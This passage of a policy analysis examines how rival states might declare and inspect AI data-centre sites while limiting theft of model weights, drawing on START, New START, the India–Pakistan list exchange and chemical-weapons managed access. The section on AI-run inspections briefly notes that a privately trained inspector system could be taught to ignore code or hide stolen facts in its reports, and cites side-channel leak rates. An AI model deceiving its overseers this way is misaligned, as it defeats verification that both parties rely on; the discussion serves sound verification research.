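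These objections are strong against limits on what AI systems can do or how armies use them, but weaker against a declaration of large buildings. Daley places clusters of AI chips somewhere between missile silos, which are large and fixed, and biotechnology, where the same tank may produce vaccines or weapons. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), which applies Coe and Vaynman's trade-off to superintelligence, is more hopeful about that narrower case. It suggests that controls on developing superintelligence could succeed even if the trade-off is not ideal.

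The problem is worst in a data centre that holds both chips and weights. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes inspectors who visit data centres, count the chips and set up cameras to make sure none leave. If State A stores Larkfield's weights in a locked room beside the main hall, an inspector who comes to count chips may also learn how visitors reach that room and who can open it. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) similarly warns that certifying the computing power in a data centre could accidentally reveal its security systems.

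It would help if A moved the stored weights to another building. But chips that are training or running a model also hold its weights in memory, so the machines that the inspector has come to count would still contain them. The danger is that an inspector could learn how to reach the machines or leave a device behind, since nobody can read the weights just by looking at a rack.

Daley points out that the same cluster may be used for commercial research, intelligence analysis and military work. To check the size of a training run, a monitor might ask how many chips there are, how they are connected and how heavily they are used. The answers could also reveal how fast a state can mobilise its computing power and which sites support national security.

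A site's address and total power reveal almost none of this. A state could also keep its best models out of some halls and admit inspectors only to those, as nuclear plants keep their inspectors away from other military work. But what inspectors saw there would be poor evidence of what happens in the closed halls.

### Adapting the model to theft

This section adapts Coe and Vaynman's work to agreements to stay vulnerable, a subject they weren't addressing. Nobody has tested the adaptation, and its numbers are invented.

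State A hosts an AI project, and State B monitors it. Arming here means that A hardens or hides the project until B can no longer disable it. A 1963 paper for the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency concluded that the Soviet Union objected to inspections mainly because they might reveal targets. That is a drawback in ordinary arms control, but a vulnerability agreement is meant to reveal targets, and its main drawback is the risk of theft.

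This change raises the minimum level of disclosure, because B needs enough information to strike A's sites as well as to catch A cheating, which is all an ordinary deal requires. For example, a sealed count might convince B that A had moved no chips, but B still wouldn't know where any of them were.

The change also reduces the conflict value that openness shifts to B. Suppose each unit of openness shifts 1.0 of conflict value to B, 0.6 because B can strike more effectively and 0.4 because it can steal more easily. If the full 1.0 counts, no deal is possible, as the last row of the earlier table shows. But if A learns as much about B's sites as B learns about A's, the two gains in striking power may roughly cancel. That would leave only the 0.4 from theft, and a deal would be possible at any chance of detection above about 0.75. If only half of the striking power cancels, 0.7 remains and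 no deal is possible.

Theft is also a poor fit for the security requirement. In the original model, a monitor that exploits what it has learned must start a war or an arms race, which ends the deal. But B could steal A's weights secretly and keep benefiting from the deal, so wanting to preserve the deal wouldn't stop it from stealing.

A therefore needs a separate limit on the added risk of theft. If A gains *g* from the deal and would lose *L* from a theft, it should accept disclosures only while they add less than *g*/*L* to the chance of theft over the life of the agreement. With a surplus of 2 shared equally, *g* is 1, so A can accept an added risk of up to 25 per cent if *L* is 4, or 10 per cent if *L* is 10. The added risks worked out earlier for Larkfield's address, floor plan and staff would all count towards this limit, and a fact that helped in repeated attempts would count more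 than once.

A deal is plausible because A can be more open about some things than others. Coe and Vaynman treat openness as one number but acknowledge that real agreements can vary which sites inspectors visit, how often they come and how many overflights they make. The facts that matter most for an attack from the air are among the least useful to a thief, so A can tell B a good deal about its targets while adding little to the risk of theft. Disclosing facts that would help B's hackers adds more to that risk, so the range of disclosure both sides can accept is probably much wider for threats of physical attack than for covert sabotage.

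False alarms are another difficulty. The monitor in Coe and Vaynman's model sometimes misses cheating but never raises a false alarm. They say a modest rate of false alarms wouldn't change their results much, but a higher rate would make a deal harder to sustain. At an AI site, defences against thieves can look like hardening against sabotage. If B had a 5 per cent chance each year of wrongly seeing a breach, A would have a 40 per cent chance of being falsely accused at least once in ten years.

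### Where the adaptation could fail

The calculation assumes that the two sides' gains in striking power cancel, but they won't if one side benefits greatly from striking first. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), Miles Brundage warns that a state may feel compelled to strike first if it thinks its rival is about to neutralise its deterrent. Karl Mueller adds that what leaders believe about the technology matters as much as what it can do. A list of sites would make it easier for leaders to act on such beliefs, even mistaken ones.

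When Coe and Vaynman extend their model so that both states can arm, a state may close itself to monitoring and then attack a rival that is still open. Two features of AI sites reduce this danger. A can't hide Larkfield again, because B already has the address. And if B destroyed Larkfield, A would still have its aircraft and hackers, so it could attack B's sites in return. The threat of retaliation is a much weaker protection against covert sabotage. Mueller notes that the victim may not know who attacked it, in which case it can't credibly threaten to retaliate.

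Stolen weights may also shift power more than a strike does, because a strike on A's sites delays A, whereas a theft brings B level with it. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a verified pause in AI development between a leader and a follower six months behind. The pause can last only while the leader would have enough time to respond if the follower secretly resumed work. In Gan's example, the follower would initially need 12 months to catch up, but this time shrinks as both countries add chips. At month 18.9 it falls below 6.89 months, and the pause stops being sustainable.

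Gan's figures come from a scenario, and the model counts the expense of monitoring but not the harm transparency does to security. Still, it suggests that a follower that stole the leader's latest weights could skip much of the work of catching up, and the time to respond might immediately fall below the threshold. Brundage offers partial reassurance, arguing that states that steal models will be limited mainly by the computing power they have to adapt and run them. In the invented example, raising the share for theft from 0.4 to 0.6 removes the band even if all the striking power cancels.

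Gan's clock also affects the lower edge of the band. As both sides install more chips, a secret advance takes less time, so monitoring that could deter one in the first year may not be enough in the third. Better monitoring technology won't necessarily help, and it may leave less room for agreement. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, expects new tools to make it possible to check compliance with AI rules without exposing secrets. Daley is more doubtful, because the same analysis that detects a forbidden training run can also extract more information from permitted data, including data that a monitor stored years earlier.

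Finally, the same disclosure would harm the two countries to different degrees. Coe and Vaynman expect a state with a free press and privately run sites to lose less from inspections than one where the government controls both. In 1951 the CIA tried to work out which superpower would learn more from mutual inspection. It expected the United States to gain more general information, because Soviet society was closed, but thought the Soviet Union would "gain heavily" in atomic research, where it knew little about American work.

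A similar comparison today would probably also have a mixed result. China would reveal more by declaring locations, because outsiders know less about its sites. The United States would risk more from theft if, as NIPP judges, China is behind in developing the most capable models. In the two-sided version of Coe and Vaynman's model, no deal is possible if the trade-off is too severe for either state. Unequal terms might therefore succeed where identical ones could fail. For instance, China could declare fewer small sites, and the United States could allow fewer visits to the halls that hold its best models.

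## Deciding who is told what, and in how much detail

Some rival states have for decades told each other the locations of the sites they most want to protect from attack. The United States and the Soviet Union did so under the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) of 1991, which limited long-range nuclear weapons. Its successor, New START, continued the exchange between the United States and Russia. India and Pakistan have exchanged lists of nuclear installations every January since 1992. Drafters of an AI declaration can borrow much from these agreements, especially on how precise to be and when to share information.

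### Coordinates and diagrams under START

The US State Department's *START Treaty Annex J to the MOU* required each party to give the latitude and longitude of its declared sites, normally to the nearest minute. A minute of latitude is about 1.85 kilometres, so a rounded position could be off by more than 900 metres. If two similar sites lay within a minute of each other, the owner added seconds, which narrow a position to about 30 metres. The other side could object that two sites looked alike, and the owner then had 15 days to explain how to tell them apart.

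For each site open to inspection, the owner also supplied a scale diagram showing the boundary, the entrances, the main roads and the outlines of buildings that held declared weapons or were designed and large enough to hold them. The diagram also outlined underground structures, but a satellite could have photographed almost everything else on it. The owner could omit a building whose entrance was too small for a missile. On some diagrams of bases for rail-mobile missiles, it could also omit the buildings where it stored re-entry vehicles, which carry the warheads.

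An owner that wanted to redraw a boundary to leave out a building had to say whether it planned to keep, convert or demolish the building, and a joint commission had to agree on the new line. An AI agreement needs a similar rule, because an owner could otherwise avoid declaring a large site by shrinking it on paper.

START's deadlines, in the US State Department's *START Treaty Notification Protocol*, depended on the event.

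| Event | When the owner had to report it |
|---|---|
| Full update of all data | Within 30 days of the end of every six-month period |
| Most other changes in the data | Within 5 days |
| New site | At least 30 days ahead |
| New missile factory | At least 90 days before the first missile left it |
| Digging for a new silo | Within 5 days of the start |
| Relocation of a mobile launcher | At least 24 hours before departure, and again within 48 hours of arrival |
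| Transport of a missile not on a launcher | Within 48 hours of the end of the journey |

An unexplained move by a mobile launcher could have looked like a violation or a preparation for war, which is probably why the owner had to announce such moves beforehand. A missile in transport was a less immediate threat, so the owner could report it later.

START also let a party suspend its notices and refuse inspections during an "operational dispersal", when it scattered its weapons in a crisis. This made sense in a treaty meant to preserve each side's ability to retaliate. The same exception would be a serious mistake in a vulnerability agreement, because a state could stop reporting where its AI sites were just when its rival most feared what was happening there.

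### Confidentiality, and what happened when New START ended

The US State Department's *START Treaty Annex 1 to Notification Protocol* sets the rules for publishing the contents of notices. The receiving state could never publish coordinates, or anyone's name or passport number. It could publish much of the rest three months after the reported activity ended. For some notices, including those about moving mobile launchers, the sender could extend this wait indefinitely. Officials who needed the information for their work could see all of it. Annex J let the owner publish its own coordinates and diagrams.

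New START, formally the *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Russian Federation* (2010), was somewhat stricter. Neither party could release coordinates, site diagrams or the identifiers of individual weapons to the public unless both agreed, and the article doesn't include START's exception for the owner. Either party could publish the total numbers of weapons. The two governments exchanged notices through their Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers. A US Department of Defense form shows how short a notice could be. To report a change, the sender filled in the type of weapon, the place and its coordinates, any identifiers, the change in number, the new total, and the date.

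In February 2023 Russia suspended its part in New START's transparency arrangements, as Perkovich recounts in *No Losers*. By then it had received American data for 12 years, and the suspension did not oblige it to return any. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, according to the encyclopedia article *New START*. Its article banning publication doesn't specify whether the ban continues after the treaty ends. An AI agreement should state explicitly that its ban does, though a former partner would still know any site addresses it had been given.

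The best-known disputes over these treaties were about compliance and suspension rather than leaks. This is only mildly reassuring, because any third country whose spies had copied the files would have had good reason to keep it secret.

### The yearly lists of India and Pakistan

On 31 December 1988, India and Pakistan signed an agreement not to attack each other's nuclear installations, and it came into force in January 1991. Every 1 January, each government must tell the other which installations the agreement covers. *Annual Exchange of Lists of Nuclear Installations and Facilities* (Pakistan Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026) describes an Indian diplomat collecting Pakistan's list in Islamabad while a Pakistani diplomat collects India's in New Delhi. Because the exchange is simultaneous, neither government can read the other's list before handing over its own.

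The arrangement has lasted through 35 exchanges in a row, according to News On AIR's *India, Pakistan exchange list of nuclear installations under agreement* (2026). The latest, which Husain (2026) covers in *India and Pakistan Exchange Lists of Nuclear Assets*, took place less than eight months after the two countries fought in May 2025. The governments announce each exchange but don't publish the lists.

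In one lasting dispute over the lists, each side has questioned whether the other's is complete, according to NTI's *India-Pakistan Non-Attack Agreement*, a summary from an American non-profit. NTI says that the agreement requires the locations of all nuclear-related facilities, but that the lists exchanged cover civilian ones. Perkovich also describes the pact as protecting *declared civilian* facilities. If the two governments interpret the scope differently, each could believe that its own list is complete and the other's is not.

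States would be more tempted to cheat on an AI vulnerability agreement than India and Pakistan are on theirs. India and Pakistan have promised not to attack the sites on each other's lists, so a site left off loses that protection. Under a vulnerability agreement, listing a site exposes it to attack, which gives its owner a reason to leave it out. If India and Pakistan still doubt each other's lists, AI rivals will have much stronger grounds for doubt.

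### Why rules for missiles don't suit weights

A leaked START declaration could help someone attack a missile but not copy it, whereas a leaked AI declaration could help a thief copy the weights.

Several of START's rules also depend on missiles being large. An owner could leave a building off the diagram if its doors were too small for a missile to fit through. A size test also works for computing power, since a 200-megawatt site can't fit in a small building, but it fails for weights, which fit on a hard drive. START also gave individual mobile missiles identifiers so that each side could keep track of them. An AI agreement could record the serial numbers of chips, but it couldn't tell copies of the same weights apart in this way because they are identical.

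START's confidentiality rules restrict only what a state does with the data it receives. This was enough for missile positions, but a treaty partner that wants to steal model weights can obey all of these rules while its intelligence service studies the declaration.

Both superpowers could also risk revealing their silos because each kept submarines at sea and didn't report their positions. Each could still retaliate if its silos were destroyed. A state that declares nearly all its AI computing power has no equivalent hidden reserve for its AI project, though it still has its ordinary armed forces.

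### Site declarations in the AI agreements of 2026

The main AI accord of 2026 doesn't appear to call for site declarations. On 29 September President Trump and six AI companies agreed on voluntary commitments. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, summarises them as internal controls, audits and board oversight, and Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* counts four layers of oversight. Trump used the occasion to support building more data centres quickly, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). The accord is between a government and its own country's companies, so a foreign rival would have learned nothing even from a list of sites made under it.

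A proposal from MIRI, the institute that favours halting advanced AI development, goes much further. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes a draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and cover clusters of chips equivalent to 16 or more H100s. The Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia has the equivalent of an estimated 81,000 H100s, about 5,000 times that threshold.

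A similar draft, on the companion website to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by two MIRI researchers, gives more detail. Under its *Article II*, three servers in one building, each with eight H100 chips, would already count as a covered cluster, and states would move such clusters into declared facilities. The commentary on *Article V* notes that gathering the chips together would make them easier to destroy if a state persistently broke the treaty, but it stops short of recommending that the facilities be away from cities. A new international agency would receive the information, and *Article III* gives it divisions for tracking chips and consolidating information.

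Of the 2026 proposals, MIRI's comes closest to a declaration of strikable AI sites, but it is for a treaty that halts AI development. Such a treaty has to account for almost every useful chip, because a small hidden cluster could break the ban. A vulnerability agreement lets development continue and only has to keep most of it open to attack, so both sides can leave out small clusters and disclose much less.

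### Who should receive the declaration

A public declaration would inform residents, but it would also give criminals and third countries a verified list in place of the rough maps they have now. The treaty partner gains nothing from publication, so governments should give addresses only to the partner and release totals to the public, as under New START. START's exception allowing each government to publish facts about its own sites is also worth copying, because it would let a government inform nearby residents without asking its rival's permission.

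The two states could give their declarations to each other directly or to a trusted third party such as MIRI's proposed agency, which could compare them and publish totals that both sides accept. But every extra set of files is another target for thieves. Suppose, as a made-up figure, that each set has a 5 per cent chance a year of being copied without authorisation. With two sets, one held by the owner and one by the partner, the chance of at least one leak in ten years is about 64 per cent. With a third set at an agency, it is about 79 per cent. Leaks are likely enough on almost any plausible figure that the parties should declare only facts whose theft they could tolerate.

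It is better for the two sides to exchange addresses directly. An agency that withheld them from the partner would cause a bigger problem, because the partner would have to ask the agency for them before attacking. Some would welcome that delay as a brake on war, but it would weaken deterrence, since the threat would depend on an organisation that might hesitate or be divided.

### How much of the layout to show

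START's diagrams are a sensible model for AI sites because they mostly stop at the outside walls. The owner can mark the site boundary and the roof outlines of the halls that contain AI chips, to show a striker what to hit and what to avoid. This is particularly important where an AI hall stands among ordinary data centres that serve banks and hospitals, and there the owner should give latitude and longitude to the second. The owner can leave out the interior, including the guard posts and any rooms for storing weights.

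An AI site's owner could also hold back the diagram until an inspection is due. In *Revamping Nuclear Arms Control*, Acton, MacDonald and Vaddi (2020) propose that the United States and Russia inspect a few pairs of empty warhead stores. They would exchange diagrams of the buildings only after agreeing which ones to inspect. The owner of an AI site would reveal less this way, but the partner would have to rely on satellite images for longer. The delay should matter little where those images already show the halls clearly.

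A state can also reveal totals while withholding details. Acton and colleagues suggest that Russia and the United States tell each other twice a year how many long-range cruise missiles they have deployed at sea, without saying which ships carry them. An AI developer's government could similarly report how much computing power a site holds without saying which chip models it uses or how the operator connects them.

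### When to report a move

Advance notice of a move lets a partner follow it as it happens, but thieves can also use the notice to learn when valuable equipment will be on the road. Acton and colleagues discuss a similar worry, that announcing missile tests might prompt spies to watch them, and conclude that this would add little to what the major powers can already observe. That conclusion applies less well to chip shipments, because a missile test is hard to miss, while a lorry full of chips looks like any other lorry.

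Reporting chip moves afterwards is probably enough. Chips do no computing while they travel, so the partner loses little by learning their destination two days after they arrive. Two days is about 1 per cent of a six-month training run.

The partner needs time to study a new site before the site starts operating, so the owner could report it within five days of breaking ground, as START required for silos, and confirm its size 90 days before the first chips start running. Satellites would probably reveal the construction, but the notice would identify it as an AI site.

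### Sealed declarations

A state could also hand over a declaration that its partner can't yet read. The simplest way is to put it in an envelope and leave it with someone both sides trust. A cryptographic technique called a commitment removes the need for a third party. It uses a hash function, which turns any text into a short string of characters, here called a fingerprint. Changing one letter of the text produces a completely different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to recover the text from its fingerprint.

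If State A wants to commit to the location of a site called Ostrand, it takes three steps:

1. A writes down the site's name, coordinates and size, and adds a long random number.
2. A puts the whole text through the hash function and gives State B the fingerprint.
3. If A later has to open the declaration, it gives B the text and the random number. B puts them through the same function and checks that the fingerprints match.

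Until A opens the text, B can't read it, and A can't change it without changing the fingerprint. The random number stops B from guessing the text. If coordinates are rounded to the nearest minute of arc, there are only about 233 million positions on Earth, so B could otherwise compute a fingerprint for every position within minutes and find the match.

Commitments would also help with ordinary exchanges. If both states exchange fingerprints of their lists first and the lists themselves an hour later, neither can secretly shorten its own list after reading the other's. India and Pakistan get much the same protection by exchanging their lists of nuclear sites simultaneously in New Delhi and Islamabad.

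But a sealed location doesn't keep a site open to attack, because B can tell from the fingerprint that A has recorded an address, but not what the address is. Even if the agreement requires A to open the entry when B challenges it, A can refuse, and is most likely to do so in a crisis, when B most wants the answer. B would then know that A had broken the agreement, but it still couldn't find the site.

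The parties could take the decision away from A by dividing the key to an encrypted list among five neutral states, so that any three could open it but any two would learn nothing. This removes A's veto but slows disclosure. Suppose B asks for the list when A's training run has two months left, and the five states take a month to agree. By the earlier delay calculation, the share of A's computing power that B must disable to set the run back by six months rises during that month from 75 to about 86 per cent.

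Sealing is therefore best for facts that B doesn't need in order to strike but may later want to check, such as chip serial numbers. If A seals an exact inventory every six months, it can't later invent a history to explain a discrepancy that an inspector finds.

### A schedule for five sites

The schedule below is for a hypothetical State A with five sites. Larkfield has 40 per cent of A's computing power, Harrowmoor 25, Tesselby 15, Quillford 12 and Ostrand 8.

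A has to decide how far down this list to disclose addresses. The three largest sites hold 80 per cent of its computing power, so B can cause a long delay by disabling them early in a run, but not late in one. With one month to go, disabling those three causes a delay of only four months, while disabling Quillford as well raises it to eleven and a half. B therefore has a good case for knowing all four addresses. Ostrand matters less, so A can keep its location sealed.

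A might abuse the sealed category by splitting a large site into several small ones and sealing them all. To prevent this, the agreement should cap sealed sites at a combined 10 per cent of A's computing power. B would then always have open addresses for the sites holding at least 90 per cent, and disabling those sites with a month to go would add at least nine months. If Ostrand grows past the cap, A has to declare its address openly.

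| Fact | Recipient | Precision | Updates | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of sites and total computing power | B and the public | Total to the nearest 10% | Yearly | Citizens can see what the agreement covers |
| Addresses of the four largest sites | B | Nearest minute, or seconds if similar buildings are close by | Every six months, changes within 5 days | B must be able to find them |
| Main use of each of the four | B | Training, serving customers, or both | Every six months | Fewer false alarms and mistaken attacks |
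| Share of computing power at each of the four | B | Nearest 5% | Every six months | B can judge how much delay it could cause |
| Outside plan of each of the four | B | Boundary and roof outlines of AI halls | Once, then before any inspection | B can tell AI halls from their neighbours |
| New site above the cap | B | Address and planned size | Within 5 days of breaking ground, again 90 days before it runs | B has time to study it |
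| Moves of more than 2% of A's computing power | B | Origin, destination and amount to the nearest 1% | Within 48 hours of arrival | B's list stays current without alerting thieves |
| Address of Ostrand | B, sealed | Exact | New fingerprint every six months | B can hold A to the entry if it finds the site |
| Chip inventories of all five | B, sealed | Exact serial numbers | New fingerprint every six months | A can't rewrite its records |
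| Floor plans, guards, staff names and places that only store weights | Nobody | None | None | They would help a thief far more than a striker |

B loses little from the rounding. It would see Quillford listed as 10 per cent instead of 12, so it would slightly underestimate the delay it could cause. The public total is even less precise and lists no locations.

If B finds a large building that it thinks belongs on the sealed list, it asks A about it. A then has to open the matching entry within, say, five days. If the fingerprint fits, A has kept its word, and the site joins the open list because B has already found it. If A has no entry for a working AI site, it has broken the agreement. If A says the building isn't an AI site, only an inspection could settle the matter. A should commit to each site separately, so that opening one entry doesn't expose the others.

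The theft risk seems tolerable. On the invented figures used earlier, an address adds 0.05 percentage points to a thief's chance of success and a building's purpose adds 0.8. If a thief tries once at each of the four open sites, disclosing both adds about 3.4 percentage points in total. The schedule therefore leaves room for error, since A's limit was 10 per cent if the harm from a theft would be ten times its gain from the agreement. Adding floor plans for the same four sites would bring the total to 10.6 points, above the limit.

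These figures apply to a state whose sites are already well known. If outsiders had only a 50% chance of finding each of A's sites, the four addresses would add 2 percentage points instead of 0.2. A would still be within its limit, but it could fairly ask for something in return, such as a higher cap on sealed sites.

### If the partner demands the locations of the weights

B may say that this schedule protects it only until A finishes a dangerous model. After that, B would want to be able to destroy every copy, so it would ask where A keeps them.

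The schedule already gives part of the answer. A site that trains or runs a model must hold its weights, so B can assume there are copies at Larkfield and probably at the other large sites. The demand is really about places that only store weights, such as backup vaults.

A list of those places would soon be unreliable. At ten gigabits a second, an ordinary speed for a fast data centre link, A could copy a two-terabyte model in about 27 minutes. Strict network limits might stop an employee from doing this, but A's government can lift them. Updating the list more often wouldn't solve the problem, and B couldn't tell a complete list from one that left out a single hard drive.

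The list would nevertheless be very useful to a thief. Suppose A stores weights in six places, and a thief has a 2 per cent chance of success at five of them and a 20 per cent chance at the sixth, which is poorly secured. A thief who chose at random would succeed 5 per cent of the time. With the list, the thief could study all six, pick the weakest and succeed 20 per cent of the time. The added 15 percentage points would bring A's total to about 18, and A could then accept the agreement only if the harm from a theft were less than about five times its gain from the agreement.

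A should fix the weak sixth site first, whatever B demands. If all six sites were as secure as the best one, the list would be less useful to a thief choosing among them, though it would still reveal sites the thief might never have found. A might reasonably refuse to discuss where the weights are kept until its storage sites had reached a high security level.

If B won't drop the demand, a rule limiting where A may keep weights would be safer than a list of where they are. New START allowed each side to base its deployed missile launchers only at declared kinds of base, so a launcher anywhere else was a violation. A could likewise promise to keep the weights of its best models only at its four openly declared sites. B would need no new addresses, and thieves would have fewer copies to target.

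To keep that promise, A would have to give up its distant backups. B could then hope to erase a model by striking four places, which would make a first strike more attractive. A would have to weigh this against the chance that it might cheat or be suspected of it, since a hidden copy would be almost impossible for B to detect. In most cases A would probably do better to offer B a larger share of its computing sites instead, perhaps by declaring Ostrand openly.

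Both states might want every copy of a model found if it escaped its developer's control. To prepare for that, A could seal a list of its storage sites, renew the fingerprint every month and agree to open the list only when both governments declare an emergency. Until then, the seal would keep the list from B's thieves, and A would have its own reason to make the list complete.

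## Checking the declarations without exposing the site

Once State A has declared its sites, State B has to check that Larkfield is an AI site of the declared size and that A hasn't left a large site off the list. B can check a declared site by visiting it, but a visit puts A's secrets at risk. To find an undeclared site, B has to search a whole country using satellites, records and informants. This search reveals little about the inside of any building but produces many false leads.

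*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) also separates declared from undeclared computing. It concludes that states could eventually become confident about both, but that many of the tools do not exist yet or have not been seriously tested.

### Managed access in chemical weapons inspections

A chemical company has trade secrets that an inspector looking for nerve gas might carry away. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, deals with this through managed access, rules that let the host cover or withhold secrets unrelated to compliance. Part X of the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* applies these rules to challenge inspections, which one member state can request in another:

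1. The requesting state explains what it suspects and why. It identifies the site with a diagram and, if possible, coordinates to the nearest second.
2. The head of the convention's organisation chooses the inspectors, none of them from either state. The host learns the location at least 12 hours before they enter the country.
3. The host accepts the requested perimeter or proposes another that contains all of it. If the two sides still disagree 72 hours after the inspectors reach the site, the host's version stands.
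4. The host starts recording every vehicle that leaves, no later than 12 hours after the inspectors enter the country. When they reach the site, they watch the exits themselves.
5. The host gives them a scale map and points out anything sensitive that has nothing to do with the suspicion.
6. The host lets them inside the perimeter within 108 hours of their arrival in the country. The two sides negotiate what they will see there.

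The host may remove papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It may limit chemical tests to checking whether a banned substance is present, or ask the inspectors to choose a certain number of buildings at random instead of entering them all. In return, it must make every reasonable effort to show that whatever it covers is unrelated to any violation, since a guilty host could otherwise cover the evidence. It might lift part of a cover, for instance, or let an inspector look in from a doorway.

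States also receive the names and nationalities of proposed inspectors in advance and have 30 days to respond to each, according to the general rules on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site. A host can therefore object to someone it suspects of spying.

The procedure looks good on paper, but its record is too thin to confirm that it works as well as it looks. For years after the convention took effect, no state requested a challenge inspection, and some officials and analysts feared that disuse would ruin the procedure's credibility.

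### An inspection at Larkfield

At Larkfield, A might declare too many chips, because any that it lists there but keeps elsewhere are safe from attack. In most arms agreements, by contrast, the host is tempted to declare too little.

Satellite estimates are too rough to catch this. Epoch AI's estimates of power are usually within a factor of 1.4, so a site declared to have 40 per cent of A's computing power might actually have between 29 and 56 per cent. An electricity meter on the incoming line would be far more precise, and B could read it without entering a hall. The best billing meters are accurate to between 0.1 and 0.5 per cent (Parshall, 2026, *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*).

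The meter could also help check what A uses the site for. Parshall cites work by Tom Kimpson and colleagues, who found that the rhythm of a data centre's power use distinguishes training from serving customers. A could disguise the rhythm with batteries or dummy work, but would have to keep doing so for months.

A meter can't tell an AI chip from an electric heater, so B still needs occasional visits. The table suggests terms for one.

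| Part of Larkfield | What an inspector may do | What A covers |
|---|---|---|
| Cooling equipment and substation | Count and photograph | Nothing |
| AI halls | Walk a fixed route and count the racks | Screens, labels and network cabling |
| Racks | Choose 60 at random and look at the chips | Everything but the chips and their serial numbers |
| Locked rooms | Look in from the doorway for racks of AI chips | Papers and equipment |
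| Guard posts and control rooms | Nothing | Everything, since the route avoids them |

Opening 60 racks is enough to expose a substantial fraud. Suppose A declares that Larkfield's 115,000 chips fill about 1,600 racks, but has left 5 per cent of the racks empty. A random sample of 60 would include at least one empty rack about 95 per cent of the time. The inspector would compare the serial numbers in the sampled racks with A's sealed inventory. A needs to seal each rack's entry separately, so that opening 60 entries doesn't expose the rest. Before anyone opens a rack, A should switch it off and remove its storage drives, so that no copy of the weights remains inside.

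Each inspector needs at least one escort. Building engineers and government officials are suitable, but staff who can copy the weights should stay away from the tour, because their names would help a thief more than anything else an inspector could learn there. A also has to decide whose inspectors to admit. Neutral inspectors would be less likely to steal for B, but Egel and Vaynman (2021) point out in *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy* that third-party monitors work only if both sides trust them to detect violations and keep secrets. As a reasonable compromise, A could admit neutral inspectors to the halls and let B's own officials read the meter outside.

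The visits seem to add an acceptable risk of theft. On the invented figures used earlier, a full floor plan adds 1.8 percentage points of risk for each site. If the covers and the fixed route keep the risk from a visit to a quarter of that, visits to all four open sites together add 1.8 points. The declaration adds another 3.4, which brings the total to 5.2, about half of A's limit of 10. Repeat visits along the same route should add little, unless an inspector leaves a device behind.

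### Inspections run by AI

*Superintelligence Strategy* suggests replacing human inspectors, who would learn secrets and might pass them on, with AI systems. It calls this idea "speculative but increasingly plausible". An AI system at the site would examine the code and commands running there, then issue a short report, or just a verdict on whether the site was creating a dangerous new model.

*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes one way to supply such a system with evidence. Devices on the data centre's network cables record what its chips are doing. A keeps the readable records, and B receives only signed fingerprints of them, as it would for a sealed declaration. B can later choose some records at random and require A to submit them for checking in a secure environment.

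A would have to trust that the system carries no information out of the building, and B would have to trust that it examines genuine records and that A hasn't interfered with it. Neither would accept a system that the other had trained in private, since the other might have taught it to ignore certain code or to hide stolen facts in its reports. The two sides could train one together and run it on hardware that both had examined. But Baker and colleagues list small computing clusters that both sides can physically secure among the things still to be built.

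Restricting what the system can send out would protect the weights well. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* calculates that a 70-billion-weight model would take over three years to leak through a five-kilobit-per-second channel. A two-terabyte model would take about a century. But a 256-bit encryption key would leak in a twentieth of a second, and the idea behind a new training method might fit on a page. The system's output should therefore be a single word, issued at fixed times.

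A one-word verdict gives B little help when the system is wrong. Suppose one inspection in a hundred takes place during a real breach, and the system catches 95 per cent of breaches but wrongly fails 2 per cent of innocent sites. In 10,000 inspections it would raise 95 correct alarms and 198 false ones, so about two-thirds of its alarms would be mistaken. A commenter on *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* worries that a cheat could exploit this by persuading everyone to ignore the alarms. A failed verdict should lead only to a human visit.

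The technology isn't ready. Baker and colleagues expect that, until researchers make substantial progress, states could get around monitoring devices on or beside the chips. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, is more hopeful. Its plan for an American-Chinese agreement relies on monitoring equipment that would take one to two years to prepare, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). A vulnerability agreement can start without this equipment because it doesn't forbid training, so B mainly needs to know where the chips are. An AI verdict would be more useful later, in a crisis, if it could convince B that a training run B was about to attack was harmless.

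### Searching with satellites

A missing site matters only if it is fairly large. The schedule already lets A seal sites with up to 10 per cent of its computing power. If A secretly hid another 10 per cent, B could disable only 80 per cent, and a strike with one month of training left would cause four months' delay instead of nine. A hidden site with 1 per cent would make little difference.

Satellites are good at finding sites large enough to matter, provided the owner hasn't tried to hide them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) puts the lower limit for detection at about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100 chips. Above that size, a data centre needs cooling towers or large chillers that look odd on such a small building. At about 1 megawatt it can use the same air-cooled chillers as a hospital or hotel, and at about 100 kilowatts it fits in a 12-metre container. The limit comes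 from a test of one open-source classifier, which found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four below. Intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

If Larkfield's 200 megawatts are 40 per cent of A's total, A has 500 megawatts and a site at the 10-megawatt limit has 2 per cent of that. Satellites are therefore far better suited to a vulnerability agreement than to MIRI's proposed halt, which would require finding clusters of 16 chips. A 10-megawatt site should remain a similar share of A's total as chips improve. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that computing per watt grows about 1.6-fold a year, but A's declared sites would benefit from that too.

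Deliberate hiding is a more serious problem. Koopmanschap and Barten say nobody can rule out hidden sites with between 10,000 and 100,000 H100s, although the upper end would be hard to hide. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts. That would be a quarter of A's computing power, but less than 1 per cent of the IT power at the sites Epoch AI has mapped. A small AI power could therefore cheat more effectively than the United States.

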